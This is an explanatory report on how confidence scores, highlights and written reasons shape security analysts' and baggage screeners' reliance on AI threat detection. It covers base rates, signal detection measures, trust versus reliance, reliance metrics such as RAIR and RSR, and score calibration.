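# How confidence scores, saliency maps and explanations affect security analysts' reliance on AI threat detection

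## The analyst's decision and what the AI shows

AI threat detection uses machine-learning models to pick out possible attacks, malicious files or dangerous objects from a much larger volume of harmless activity and items. Organisations use it in security operations centres (SOCs), where teams monitor computers and networks, and at X-ray checkpoints, where screeners look at images of bags. The system issues an alert when something may be a threat, and in most cases an SOC analyst or checkpoint screener then judges whether the threat is real.

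Some systems show only the alert. Others add a confidence score, a highlighted region, a ranked list of features or a written reason, which are meant to help the analyst follow the system when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. How well they work depends partly on conditions the display can't change, such as how much time and other evidence the analyst has and how many of the alerts are real.

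### One alert in a SOC

Software monitors network traffic, individual machines and user accounts, and turns some of what it records into alerts. The alerts and the underlying logs go into a SIEM (security information and event management system), a searchable store with a dashboard. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two jobs that AI can do here. A detector produces alerts from raw records, and a screening model filters, ranks or groups existing alerts. An analyst who sees a "high priority" label may therefore be looking at one model's ranking of another model's output.

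*Too Much to Trust?* (Rastogi, Pant and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how the work passes between people. At 14:05, someone at an outside address tries twice to log in to a company's remote-access network as the user jsmith and fails. A third attempt succeeds at 14:06. Within two minutes, the logs record a 10 MB transfer between that address and an internal machine, then a 50 MB transfer, which sets off a warning.

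A tier-1 analyst sees the alert first and triages it, quickly deciding whether to dismiss, investigate or escalate it. Two failed logins and a successful one could come from an employee who mistyped a password or an attacker who guessed one. The outside address is unfamiliar, so the analyst escalates the alert. A tier-2 analyst then compares records from the firewall and other systems, looks the address up in threat intelligence (shared information about known attackers), and checks whether other machines are affected. A tier-3 analyst does a forensic examination of the internal machine, looks for signs that the intruder moved further, and rewrites the detection rules. If the attack is real, containment and recovery follow.

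The two possible errors at triage have very different consequences. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) points out that a closed alert may get no further review, so a real attack can proceed unseen, while a needless escalation takes up a colleague's attention. Tier 1 analysts make this choice for large numbers of alerts. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues) analysed four years of network alerts from a nine-person SOC at a US supercomputing centre. The monitoring tool generated between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, and an automatic system handled some of them. *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026) reports that in many organisations nearly half of all alerts go uninvestigated.

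Nobody has good figures for how long an analyst spends on each alert. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), an economic model of SOC work, assumes that triage takes 20% of the effort, analysis 50% and documentation 30%. Those shares come from operational experience that senior practitioners reviewed, because there is no standard way to measure the work. The pressure eases after triage. At the supercomputing centre, staff detected 66% of successful attacks on the same day, but the investigations that followed took an average of 53 days.

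### One bag at a checkpoint

An X-ray machine measures how strongly the contents of a bag absorb the beam. *Towards Automatic Threat Detection* (Akcay and Breckon, 2020) describes how modern machines scan at more than one energy, estimate the density and effective atomic number of each material, and convert these into false colours. Many also take images from several angles, and computed tomography (CT) scanners build a three-dimensional image. A detection model runs on the same data and may mark a region as a possible knife, gun or explosive. The screener then clears the bag or sends it for a further check, typically a hand search.

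Ortyl's *AI-Based Algorithms Elevate Airport Security Screening* describes the AI as decision support, with people still judging the alarms. Ortyl is an engineer at Leidos, which sells such technology, so this is a vendor's account.

The screener has a line of passengers waiting and little to go on besides the image, while a SOC analyst can search logs and read colleagues' notes. Clutter makes the image harder to read, and Akcay and Breckon cite evidence that screeners detect markedly fewer threats when passengers leave laptops in their bags. However, a hand search usually settles the matter within minutes, whereas a SOC investigation can end without a firm answer. Normally, nobody in either setting learns that a case was wrongly cleared. Checkpoint trainers get around this with threat image projection, in which software inserts the image of a threat into a scan of a harmless bag, so they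 know the right answer in advance.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

Signal detection theory, the standard framework for decisions of this kind, sorts them into four outcomes. When a threat is real, an alarm is a hit and silence is a miss. When a case is harmless, an alarm is a false alarm and silence is a correct rejection. The hit rate is the share of real threats that raise an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that do.

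These terms apply to the detector, to the analyst and to the two together. If the detector flags an intrusion and the analyst dismisses the alert, the alert counts as a hit for the detector, but the organisation has still missed the attack.

A high hit rate alone means little, since a detector that flags everything has a hit rate of 100%. Researchers therefore use a measure of sensitivity called d' ("d-prime"):

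d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a standard bell curve, counted in standard deviations. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is about 1.28 and z(0.01) is about −2.33. Each case can be pictured as a point on a scale of suspiciousness, where harmless cases form one bell curve and threats form another, further up. If the curves have the same spread, d' is the distance between their centres. Lowering the alarm threshold produces more hits and more false alarms but leaves d' unchanged, so researchers can tell a person who has become better at spotting threats from one who has only become readier to raise the alarm. A d' of zero means that the alarm goes off as often for harmless cases as for threats.

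The analyst at the dashboard faces a different question: given that this alert has fired, how likely is it to be real? The answer is the positive predictive value (PPV), which engineers also call precision:

PPV = hits ÷ (hits + false alarms)

### Why a good detector gives mostly false alerts

Suppose a SOC records 100,000 events, 100 of them malicious, and its detector has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%.

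| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 90 hits | 10 misses | 100 |
| Harmless | 999 false alarms | 98,901 correct rejections | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

The PPV is 90 ÷ 1,089, or about 8%. Eleven of every twelve alerts are false, although d' is about 3.6, which is very good discrimination. The cause is the low base rate, the share of threats among all events. Harmless events outnumber malicious ones by 999 to 1, so even a 1% false-alarm rate produces far more false alerts than a 90% hit rate produces true ones. An alert multiplies the odds that an event is malicious by 90 (the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate), but this raises them only from 1:999 to about 1:11.

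If 10,000 of the 100,000 events were malicious, the same detector would raise 9,000 true alerts and 900 false ones, a PPV of 91%. A detector can therefore look excellent on a test set with many attacks and then disappoint in use. Overall accuracy also hides the problem, because the detector in the table classifies about 99.0% of events correctly, while one that never raised an alert would classify about 99.9% correctly.

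If the bell-curve model holds and d' stays at 3.6, raising the threshold to cut the false-alarm rate to 0.1% lifts the PPV to about 41%. But the hit rate falls to about 70%, so 30 attacks get through instead of 10. Stefan Axelsson made the base-rate argument about intrusion detection more than two decades ago, and Ndichu and colleagues still count the base-rate problem among the main drivers of alert fatigue.

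Measured base rates can be far lower than in the example. At the supercomputing centre, Yang and colleagues could tie only 0.01% of alerts to successful attacks, and even that figure comes from a few incidents, some of which triggered many alerts. In one intrusion in November 2021, a single compromised server triggered 1,069 alerts of the same type. Despite the many false alarms, the network alerts failed to reveal 4 of the 11 successful attacks in the period.

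The PPV at the centre was 0.01% if only successful break-ins count as threats, but over a quarter if failed attempts count as well, because at least 27% of the alerts came from real attacks that failed. Another 49% were benign triggers, where a rule correctly matched its pattern but the activity had a legitimate explanation. In *99% False Positives*, a qualitative study of 21 security practitioners, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic likewise found that most supposed false positives were benign triggers. An analyst can rarely dismiss a benign trigger from the alert alone, because the explanation depends on local knowledge, such as which old system the company has chosen to leave unpatched.

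### The same alert, shown four ways

An analyst with a queue of such alerts needs a way to find the real ones. The displays in use give different information to help with this. The table shows the remote-login alert and a suspicious bag in each type of display, with invented numbers.

| Display | Login alert | X-ray image |
|---|---|---|
| Bare verdict | "Suspicious login: jsmith." | An alarm light, or the words "possible knife". |
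| Confidence score | "Suspicious login: jsmith, 0.92." | "Possible knife, 0.92." |
| Attribution or highlight | The verdict with a ranked list: unfamiliar address +0.41, failures then success +0.27, transfer size +0.18. | The image with a heat map, brightest over the region that most influenced the output. |
| Written reason | "Two failed logins from an unfamiliar address preceded a success, and a 50 MB transfer followed. The password may be stolen." | "A thin, dense object with a blade-like outline lies under the laptop." |

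A confidence score lets the analyst rank alerts, which a bare verdict does not. A score of 0.92 means that 92 in 100 such alerts are real only if the scores are well calibrated, meaning that they match observed frequencies. The ranked list is a feature attribution, which gives each input feature a number for how much it moved the model's output. The heat map is a saliency map, the equivalent for images, and marks the pixels that influenced the result. Many X-ray systems instead draw a box where the detector has located the suspected object, which may not coincide with those pixels. The written reason is the easiest to read and to check against the logs, but it can describe the evidence correctly without describing how the model reached its verdict.

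### How far language models now do the triage

Large language models can write the reason for an alert, run the log searches behind it, and recommend closing or escalating the alert. AI use in general is widespread but loosely organised. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) reports that 79% of 444 respondents in monitoring or security operations roles used AI or machine-learning tools of some kind, 36% as a defined part of SOC operations and 43% outside any defined workflow.

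*Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break* (Nath, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines 892 Reddit posts about language models, written by self-described practitioners between December 2022 and September 2025. Of the 325 posts that mentioned a use, 139 concerned triage and incident response. Most described the model as an aid to an analyst who still made the decision. Some teams let the model make a first pass over high-volume alerts, and only five posts described fully autonomous handling. One senior analyst reported that average triage time had fallen from 45 minutes to under two, but added that the team did not let the tool take actions. People who post on Reddit may be keener on new tools than their colleagues, and the models have improved considerably since those posts. The study is therefore better evidence of how people divide the work than of what the tools can now do.

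Benchmarks from 2026 suggest that an agent's design strongly affects how many attacks it misses. Tsegai and colleagues replayed four days of recorded activity, gave language-model agents 1,247 alerts, 225 of them attack-related, and let them search the logs. All the agents used the same underlying model, so differences in their results reflect how they organised the investigation. Five common designs each missed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts. The agents often treated an empty search as grounds for dismissal, and four of the five designs dismissed at least 88% of attack alerts when searches for surrounding activity found nothing. Asking a model to review its own decision made the results worse, and in one design the review corrected 16 errors but introduced 79. A new design, in which one agent had to commit to a decision, a second challenged it and a third judged between them, missed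 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts.

Those figures imply that about 230 alerts reached a person and only about a dozen were harmless, a PPV of roughly 95%. But attacks made up 18% of the sample. If only one alert in a thousand were real, the same hit and false-alarm rates would give a PPV of about 8%, the worked example's starting figure. Nearly all the attack alerts also came from two rules about web-server errors, which cover a small part of what a SOC handles. *SIR-Bench* (2026) tested a different agent on 794 cases, of which 475 were real threats. The agent caught 97.1% of the threats but rejected only 73.4% of the false alarms, so in a low-threat queue it would leave analysts with many harmless cases. Field evidence is even more limited. Only a small subset of the 87 core studies that Ndichu and colleagues reviewed came from working SOCs.

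Government agencies accept automation in the early stages of threat detection and response but are warier of it in later ones. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* recommends automated triage of logs from internet-facing services, with narrow, pre-approved automated responses. NCSC-NZ's *Opportunities for AI in Cyber Defence* (2026), which New Zealand's cyber security centre wrote with its Australian, British and Canadian counterparts, calls human oversight essential. People therefore still handle escalated and ambiguous alerts, make decisions with serious consequences, such as cutting off a server that the business depends on, and check the AI assistant's conclusions. That last task is new, and analysts doing it often see a verdict and a plausible reason for it before they have looked at any logs.

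## Trust, reliance and how to measure them

An analyst who reads the AI's verdict before opening the logs may accept it because they trust the tool or because many other alerts are waiting, and the ticket looks the same in both cases. Researchers therefore distinguish trust, which is what an analyst thinks of a system, from reliance, which is what the analyst does with its output. They also need a standard for judging whether the analyst's action was sensible, which has been harder to establish.

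### An attitude and a behaviour

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent, which may be a machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable if the agent fails. Much of the later research uses this definition. Reliance refers to behaviour, specifically whether the person uses the automation.

Lee and See use a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes such as trust, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour such as reliance. For example, an analyst who believes that a tool caught most of last year's password attacks expects it to help with the next one (trust), intends to escalate what it flags (intention), and escalates the jsmith login alert (reliance). Circumstances can prevent reliance even when the analyst trusts the tool. Lee and See mention operators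 who trust the automation and intend to use it but don't have time to engage it.

People can also rely on advice without trusting its source. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) give the example of a customer who distrusts a bank adviser but decides that following the advice is still the best option. Similarly, SOC analysts who distrust a detection tool would still rely on it if a rule said they must escalate every alert it marks critical.

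Some researchers define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, and *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) still uses this definition. Lee and See object to treating trust as an intention or a behaviour because its effects are then confused with those of workload and self-confidence. For example, if a manager takes a falling escalation rate as a sign of falling trust, the actual cause might be an understaffed shift.

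### Acting on alarms and relaxing in silence

A detector gives information both when it raises an alarm and when it stays silent. In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, Meyer distinguishes compliance, which means acting when the system raises an alarm, from reliance, which in this narrow sense means relaxing when it is silent. A baggage screener who sends every marked bag for a hand search is complying, and one who only glances at unmarked bags is relying.

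In principle, compliance should depend on the detector's PPV, and narrow reliance on its negative predictive value (NPV), the share of events without an alert that are harmless. In the earlier example of 100 attacks among 100,000 events, the PPV was about 8% and the NPV about 99.99%. An analyst would have good reason to doubt any single alert and to leave alone any single event without one, even though the detector missed ten attacks.

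In experiments, false alarms affect both compliance and narrow reliance. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006), 32 students tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching a hard-to-read gauge for failures. Some worked unaided, and others had a spoken alert that was perfect, prone to false alarms or prone to misses. The alert prone to false alarms gave 32 false alarms in 80 trials but never missed a failure, so silence always meant there was no failure. Yet students with this alert tracked the target worse during silent periods than those with the perfect one, presumably because they kept checking the gauge. They were also worse at detecting failures than students with no alert (a d' of 2.04 against 3.03). Misses seemed to reduce only narrow reliance.

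Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (2012), used a task closer to baggage screening. Sixty students looked for two seconds at a blurred grid of digits and decided whether it contained a 3, which counted as a threat. In some blocks a red or green cue came first. The measure was how far each cue moved the student's threshold for calling a threat:

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

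A lower c means that a person is more ready to say "threat". Compliance is c without cues minus c after a red cue, and reliance is c after a green cue minus c without cues. A value of zero on either measure means the cue did not change c. For example, a student with 70% hits and 30% false alarms without cues has a c of 0. If red cues raise those rates to 90% and 60%, c falls to about −0.77 and compliance is 0.77.

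Raising the NPV from 75% to 95% had no detectable effect on compliance, but the PPV did affect reliance. When only 75% of red cues were correct, students showed no reliance on green cues, although 90% of those were correct. Reliance appeared when 95% of red cues were correct. Threats were present in half the trials of both experiments and the participants were students, so the size of these effects could be quite different in a SOC or at a checkpoint. But the results suggest that false alerts can do more harm than taking up analysts' time, because they also make people stop believing the tool when it raises no alert.

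Research on AI advice mostly uses "reliance" in the broad sense, to mean whatever a person does with the system's output, and measures of appropriate reliance are based on the same definition.

### Trust that matches the tool

Calibration and resolution are two of the three ways Lee and See describe how well trust matches a system's abilities. Calibration is how closely the level of trust matches the level of capability. Overtrust means expecting more than the system can do, and distrust means expecting less. Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. For example, resolution is poor if an update raises the share of correct alerts from 50% to 95% but the analyst's expectation rises only from 70% to 75%.

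Specificity is the degree to which trust is tied to a particular function or moment. Suppose a tool is right on 95% of its malware alerts and 45% of its unusual-login alerts. An analyst who expects 70% from both has low functional specificity. This trust is well calibrated for an even mix of the two, but much too low for malware alerts and much too high for unusual-login alerts. An analyst with high temporal specificity adjusts trust as conditions change. If the company moves its servers over a weekend, much harmless activity will look odd, and this analyst will expect the tool to be less accurate until Monday.

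Score calibration is a property of the model alone, so it is different from trust and reliance. An analyst can ignore scores that are perfectly calibrated.

Good average calibration doesn't guarantee good decisions. Suppose a tool is right on 80 of 100 alerts, and an analyst trusts it exactly 80% and follows it on a random 80% of them. On average, the analyst will follow 64 of the 80 correct alerts and override 4 of the 20 wrong ones, making 68 right decisions. Following every alert would have given 80. The analyst's trust and rate of following both match the tool's accuracy, but the decisions are worse than the tool's own because the analyst's choice of which alerts to follow is unrelated to which are correct. The analyst needs some way to tell the correct alerts from the wrong ones.

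### What counts as appropriate

Appropriate reliance is usually defined as following the system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Accepting a wrong output is over-reliance, and rejecting a correct one is under-reliance.

Under the usual definition, whether reliance is appropriate depends on how the decision turns out, which can be unfair. Suppose the jsmith login came from an address with a record of attacks, the employee could not be reached, and the 50 MB transfer contained customer files, so an analyst escalates the alert. Two days later, the analyst learns that jsmith was backing up a laptop from a hotel whose network had once been hijacked. By this definition the analyst over-relied on a wrong alert, even though any competent colleague would have done the same. An analyst who overrode a wrong alert on a coin toss would get credit for appropriate reliance.

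Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, take up Fok and Weld's distinction between outcome-graded and strategy-graded reliance. The first is judged by whether the advice proved correct, the second by whether following it was the better choice given the expected performance of the person and the AI. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) combine the two by saying that people should follow a system in the kinds of situation where it outperforms humans, and ideally reject every wrong output. Luck tends to even out over hundreds of alerts, so outcomes are a workable basis for comparing displays, but a poor one for judging one analyst's decision after an incident.

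Whether an analyst relies too much on a system also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. With a PPV of 8%, an analyst who investigates every alert acts on a false one eleven times out of twelve. Investigating every alert is still the right policy if missing an attack does more than about 11 times as much harm as a needless investigation. In threat detection, then, a high rate of acting on false alerts is not in itself evidence of over-reliance.

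### Counting the switches

When an analyst and an AI reach the same verdict, the verdict alone can't show whether the analyst relied on the AI or would have got there anyway. Schemmer and colleagues therefore ask people for a judgement before they see the AI's advice and again afterwards, and count only the cases in which the first judgement and the advice differ in correctness. They calculate two shares:

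RAIR (relative AI reliance) = cases where the person switches to the AI's right answer ÷ all cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right

RSR (relative self-reliance) = cases where the person keeps their own right answer ÷ all cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong

A low RAIR indicates under-reliance, and a low RSR indicates over-reliance. Both run from 0 to 100%. Schemmer and colleagues don't expect anyone to reach the ideal of 100% on both, because some AI errors follow no pattern that a person could detect.

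Suppose an analyst judges 100 alerts as real or harmless. The analyst's first judgement and the AI are both right on 56 alerts, only the AI is right on 24, only the analyst on 14, and neither on 6. Alone, the AI would get 80 right and the analyst 70. The table compares two analysts who start with these results and two fixed policies. It assumes that nobody changes a verdict the AI agrees with.

| | Switches when AI is right (of 24) | Switches when AI is wrong (of 14) | RAIR | RSR | Final verdicts right |
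|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst A | 18 | 4 | 75% | 71% | 84 |
| Analyst B | 8 | 14 | 33% | 0% | 64 |
| Always follow the AI | 24 | 14 | 100% | 0% | 80 |
| Never follow the AI | 0 | 0 | 0% | 100% | 70 |

Both analysts switched 22 times. Analyst A did better than either the AI or the unaided analyst, while B would have done better ignoring the AI. In signal detection terms, correct AI advice is the signal and a switch is the alarm, so RAIR is the hit rate and 1 − RSR is the false-alarm rate. Analyst A's d' for detecting good advice is about 1.2. Analyst B's is negative because B switched more readily when the AI was wrong. The analyst who followed a random 80% of alerts would have a d' of zero.

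Schemmer and colleagues also propose a criterion for appropriate reliance, which is that the person and the AI together outperform each of them alone. Analyst A meets it with 84. The criterion is less helpful when one partner is much stronger. If an AI is right 99 times in 100 and the analyst cannot spot the exception, always following the AI is sensible but does not meet the criterion.

RAIR and RSR leave out the 62 alerts on which the analyst and the AI agreed. This is reasonable for measuring reliance, but both were wrong on six of those alerts, which may include attacks that both dismissed. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, describe an alternative by Cabitza and colleagues called the dominance view. It classifies every combination of first judgement, advice and final decision by whether the AI's influence helped or harmed. *Evaluating the Influences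 of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) adds that this approach uses odds ratios instead of proportions. RAIR and RSR also give a missed attack the same weight as a needless escalation.

A bigger obstacle in a SOC is that the measures require analysts to judge an event before they see the AI's advice. Analysts usually learn of an event from the alert itself, so they have no earlier opinion to compare. A SOC could collect first judgements by hiding the AI's verdict on a sample of resolved cases, but analysts who have to commit to a judgement first may treat the advice differently than they do on a normal shift.

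### A benchmark from decision theory

Guo and colleagues note that experiments seem to show people relying on AI both too little and too much. Teams of people and AI often do worse than the AI alone, which suggests that people follow it too little. But many errors come from people accepting wrong advice, which suggests that they follow it too much. Guo and colleagues propose separating how often a person follows the AI from how well the person chooses when to follow it.

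The reliance level is the share of disagreements in which the person goes with the AI. For both analysts in the example, it is 22 out of 38, or 58%. Guo and colleagues then compare the person with an imaginary rational decision-maker who sees the evidence, the AI's verdict and the person's first judgement. This decision-maker knows how likely the verdict and the judgement are each to be right in such a case, and picks the one with the higher expected payoff.

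The calculation has four parts, here with one point for each correct verdict:

- The baseline is the better score of always following the AI or always following the person. Here it is 80.
- The benchmark is the rational decision-maker's score. If the evidence always showed who was right, this would be 56 + 24 + 14 = 94. The most that combining the two could add is therefore 14 points.
- A rational decision-maker limited to 22 switches would make all of them on alerts where the AI was right, and would score 56 + 22 + 14 = 92. The missing 2 points are the reliance loss, 14% of the possible gain.
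- The distance from 92 to the person's actual score is the discrimination loss, which comes from following the AI on the wrong cases. It is 8 points for analyst A (57% of the possible gain) and 28 points for B (200%, since B fell far below the baseline).

The ideal reliance level here is 24 out of 38, or 63%, so in Guo and colleagues' terms both analysts slightly under-rely. That label is odd for B, who accepted all 14 of the AI's correctable errors. By the usual case-by-case definition, B over-relied 14 times and under-relied 16 times. A report of over-reliance therefore needs to specify whether analysts followed the AI too often overall or accepted particular wrong outputs.

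The benchmark also doesn't penalize the analyst who escalated the well-supported false alert, because a rational decision-maker with the same evidence would have escalated it too. For the same reason, 94 is too high a target when the logs don't contain enough evidence to decide every case correctly. If the best attainable score were 88, analyst A would have achieved half of the possible gain over the AI alone, instead of 29%.

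Applying the method to published data changed the interpretation of some results. In an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, online participants answered law-school admission questions with AI help. Explanations did not measurably improve their performance, and the researchers suggested over-reliance as the reason. Guo and colleagues found that participants followed the AI more often than was ideal, but that this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. If the same were true of a SOC, telling analysts to be more sceptical of the tool in general would do little good. They would need help recognising the kinds of alert it gets wrong.

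In another of the experiments, by Lai and Tan, participants tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better at this that even a rational decision-maker would have gained little from the human judgements. The task therefore left people almost no room to improve on the AI, whichever display they saw.

The third reanalysis is of a study in which Fogliato and colleagues asked online participants to estimate whether defendants would be arrested again. Participants who made their own estimate before seeing the AI's had a lower reliance loss than those who saw the AI's straight away, but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Making an estimate first seems to have changed how much people relied on the AI without helping them tell when it was right.

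In threat detection, this approach lets researchers set payoffs that reflect real consequences, such as counting a missed attack as bad as 50 needless escalations. But the benchmark is hard to estimate when every case is different, as with most security incidents, because researchers can't observe how often the AI is right "in such a case". Guo and colleagues calculate an upper limit by treating the actual outcomes as if they had been knowable, and a lower limit by grouping similar cases. The framework also assumes a choice between two verdicts, whereas an analyst can keep an alert open and look for more evidence. And it can't show whether discrimination loss came from people misjudging the AI or misjudging their own ability.

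### What questionnaires, agreement and accuracy miss

In trust questionnaires, people rate how far they agree with statements such as "In my opinion, the AI is trustworthy". These questionnaires are cheap to run and measure something real, but trust is only one influence on reliance, and a general rating can't show which outputs a person would accept. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' self-rated reliance explained about 18% of the variation in how often they followed the AI's advice. This link is moderate, and it doesn't show whether the advice they followed was good.

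Trust ratings can also stay flat while behaviour changes. Schemmer and colleagues had 200 online workers judge whether hotel reviews were fake, with the influential words highlighted for half of the workers. Average trust was 4.45 out of 7 without highlights and 4.40 with them, but RAIR rose from 30% to 39%, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. RSR barely changed.

In a security experiment, *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026) found a larger gap. They gave 57 people with some AI experience 20 intrusion alerts from a drone network, 6 of them wrong. Trust ratings were almost identical for a dashboard (4.20) and a chat interface (4.23), but average RSR was 29% with the dashboard and 11% with the chat. Those averages are rough, because RSR counts only wrong alerts that a participant had first judged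 correctly, at most six per person. Even so, nobody could have told from the trust ratings that the chat group gave up correct judgements more often. Some studies still use ratings alone to test "trust calibration", including *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (Newen, Bodemer and colleagues, 2025), which had 196 online participants.

Agreement rates record behaviour. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives the two common versions. The agreement fraction is the share of final decisions that match the AI's, and the switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the AI's answer. Neither depends on whether the AI was right. Analysts A and B have the same switch fraction (58%) and agreement fraction (84%), but A made 20 more correct decisions. In a SOC where 8% of alerts are real, a perfect analyst would agree with 8% of them, and an analyst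 who escalated everything would agree with all of them. A vendor's claim that analysts accept 90% of a tool's alerts therefore means little without the PPV.

Accuracy is the measure that matters most to the organisation, but it combines the analyst's skill with the AI's and depends on the mix of cases. In the worked example,

final verdicts right = 56 + (24 × RAIR) + (14 × RSR)

An analyst who always follows the AI gets 80 right. So does one who switches to the AI's answer on 16 of the 24 alerts where the AI alone is right and 6 of the 14 where it is wrong. If the AI got worse, the first analyst would accept all its errors, while the second would catch some of them. Nguyen and colleagues' results show the same problem. Accuracy was 62% with no explanation and 74% with the dashboard, but RSR fell from 57% to 29%. Accepting the AI's answer more often raised accuracy because the AI was right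 on 14 of the 20 alerts. Against an attacker who had learned to fool the model, the same habit could be a serious weakness.

A single score for appropriate reliance can mislead in the same way. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised the overall score by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and 3.8 with another. But participants corrected wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without (40.0%), and there was no evidence that the effect of explanations depended on whether the advice was right. When an AI is right more often than not, anything that makes people follow its advice more, whether the advice is right or wrong, will raise such a score.

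### Measures in recent studies

Researchers have not settled on a standard measure of appropriate reliance. Raees and Papangelis searched for experiments published since 2018 that measured it objectively, and found 22. Ten used the older approach of counting accepted errors and rejected correct advice, ten used the approach behind RAIR and RSR, and two used the dominance view. Accuracy was still the most common metric, reported in 16 studies. Twenty of the 22 studies recruited laypeople or online workers, so there is little evidence on how any of the measures work with experts.

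Some recent work also looks at what people base their decisions on. Raees and Papangelis report that Morrison and colleagues extended RAIR and RSR to cases where the AI's answer is right but its explanation is wrong, or the reverse. An analyst who accepts a correct alert for a bad reason may be misled by the same reason next time. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* recorded separately whether participants used the AI's explanation and whether they used the underlying evidence. Those who used the explanation more tended to report relying more on the AI, while those who used the evidence more tended to report relying on it less. SOC software could record something similar, such as whether an analyst opened the raw logs before closing an alert. This doesn't require knowing whether the alert was real, but opening a log doesn't prove that the analyst understood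 it.

Any measure that distinguishes right advice from wrong requires a known answer for each case. Checkpoint trainers know the answer for threats inserted by threat image projection, so they could compare how screeners treat the inserted threats that the AI marks with how they treat those it misses. SOCs would have to use past incidents or simulated attacks, and include enough cases where the AI is wrong. If a tool errs on 5% of cases, 100 alerts would contain about five errors. An analyst who initially judged three of those five correctly could only score an RSR of 0, 33, 67 or 100%.

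## Threat confidence scores

Many detection tools show a number beside each alert, like the 0.92 on the jsmith login. An analyst may use it to choose which alert to open next or to decide whether to escalate a doubtful one. Whether the number is useful for these decisions depends on what it measures, and security products show quite different quantities in the same format.

### Four numbers that look alike

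A probability of threat estimates how likely a case is to be a real attack or a dangerous object. Label confidence is the model's estimated probability that its verdict is right, whether that verdict is "threat" or "harmless". When a model chooses between these two labels, the two numbers are equal for cases it labels as threats, but an event marked "harmless, 0.92" has only an 8% probability of threat. If an analyst sorted all events by label confidence, near-certain attacks and near-certain harmless events would be mixed at the top of the list, with the doubtful cases at the bottom.

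An anomaly score measures how unusual an event is. One common method, the isolation forest, repeatedly splits the data at random and gives high scores to events that end up alone after a few splits. But an unusual event, such as a one-off backup at 3 a.m., can be harmless, and an attacker with a stolen password can look ordinary. Rescaling the scores to between 0 and 1 doesn't turn them into probabilities.

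A severity rating estimates how much harm a threat would do if it were real. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), for example, rates software flaws from 0 to 10. A flaw can be rated 9.2 whether or not anyone is exploiting it.

*Risk Averse Alert Prioritization for IDS Using Subnormal Gaussian Fuzzy Models* (2026) compares ways of ranking intrusion alerts. When the detector was an isolation forest, the performance of ranking by confidence score alone dropped sharply because the scores did not behave like attack probabilities. A ranking that also used severity stayed stable. In a separate test on a fixed set of alerts, multiplying every confidence score by 1.15 (with a cap at 1) reduced the confidence-only ranking's performance by only 0.13%, since the order of the alerts hardly changed. A tool can therefore rank alerts well even when its scores are inaccurate as probabilities, and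 an analyst who only works down the list would have no reason to notice.

Some tools show both a confidence score and a risk score. *Semantic Multi-Agent Intrusion Detection for IoT* (2026) describes one such detector for connected devices. Its confidence score reflects how far its reasoning stages agree, and its risk score rises with inconsistencies and signs of manipulation. Average confidence was 0.91 when the detector was right and 0.73 when it was wrong. Most people would find 0.73 fairly reassuring, so analysts would need to know that it was the average for this detector's mistakes.

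### Checking scores against outcomes

Scores are well calibrated if 80% of the cases with a score of 0.8 are threats, and likewise for every other score. Testing this requires resolved cases. The tester groups them by score and compares the average score in each group with the share of real threats. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the size of each group:

ECE = sum over groups of (cases in group ÷ all cases) × |share of threats − average score|

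Suppose a tool gives 60 alerts a score of 0.9 and 40 alerts a score of 0.3. If 42 of the alerts scored 0.9 are real (70%) and 12 of those scored 0.3 are real (30%), the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence score and the outcome, where a threat counts as 1 and a harmless case as 0. Lower is better for both the Brier score and the ECE. In the example, the Brier score is 0.234, and replacing every 0.9 with 0.7 would lower it to 0.210 and the ECE to zero. Unlike the ECE, the Brier score also depends on how well the tool separates threats from harmless cases. A tool that gave all 100 alerts a score of 0.54, the overall share of threats, would have an ECE of zero but be useless for triage. Its Brier score would be 0.248, higher than the other two.

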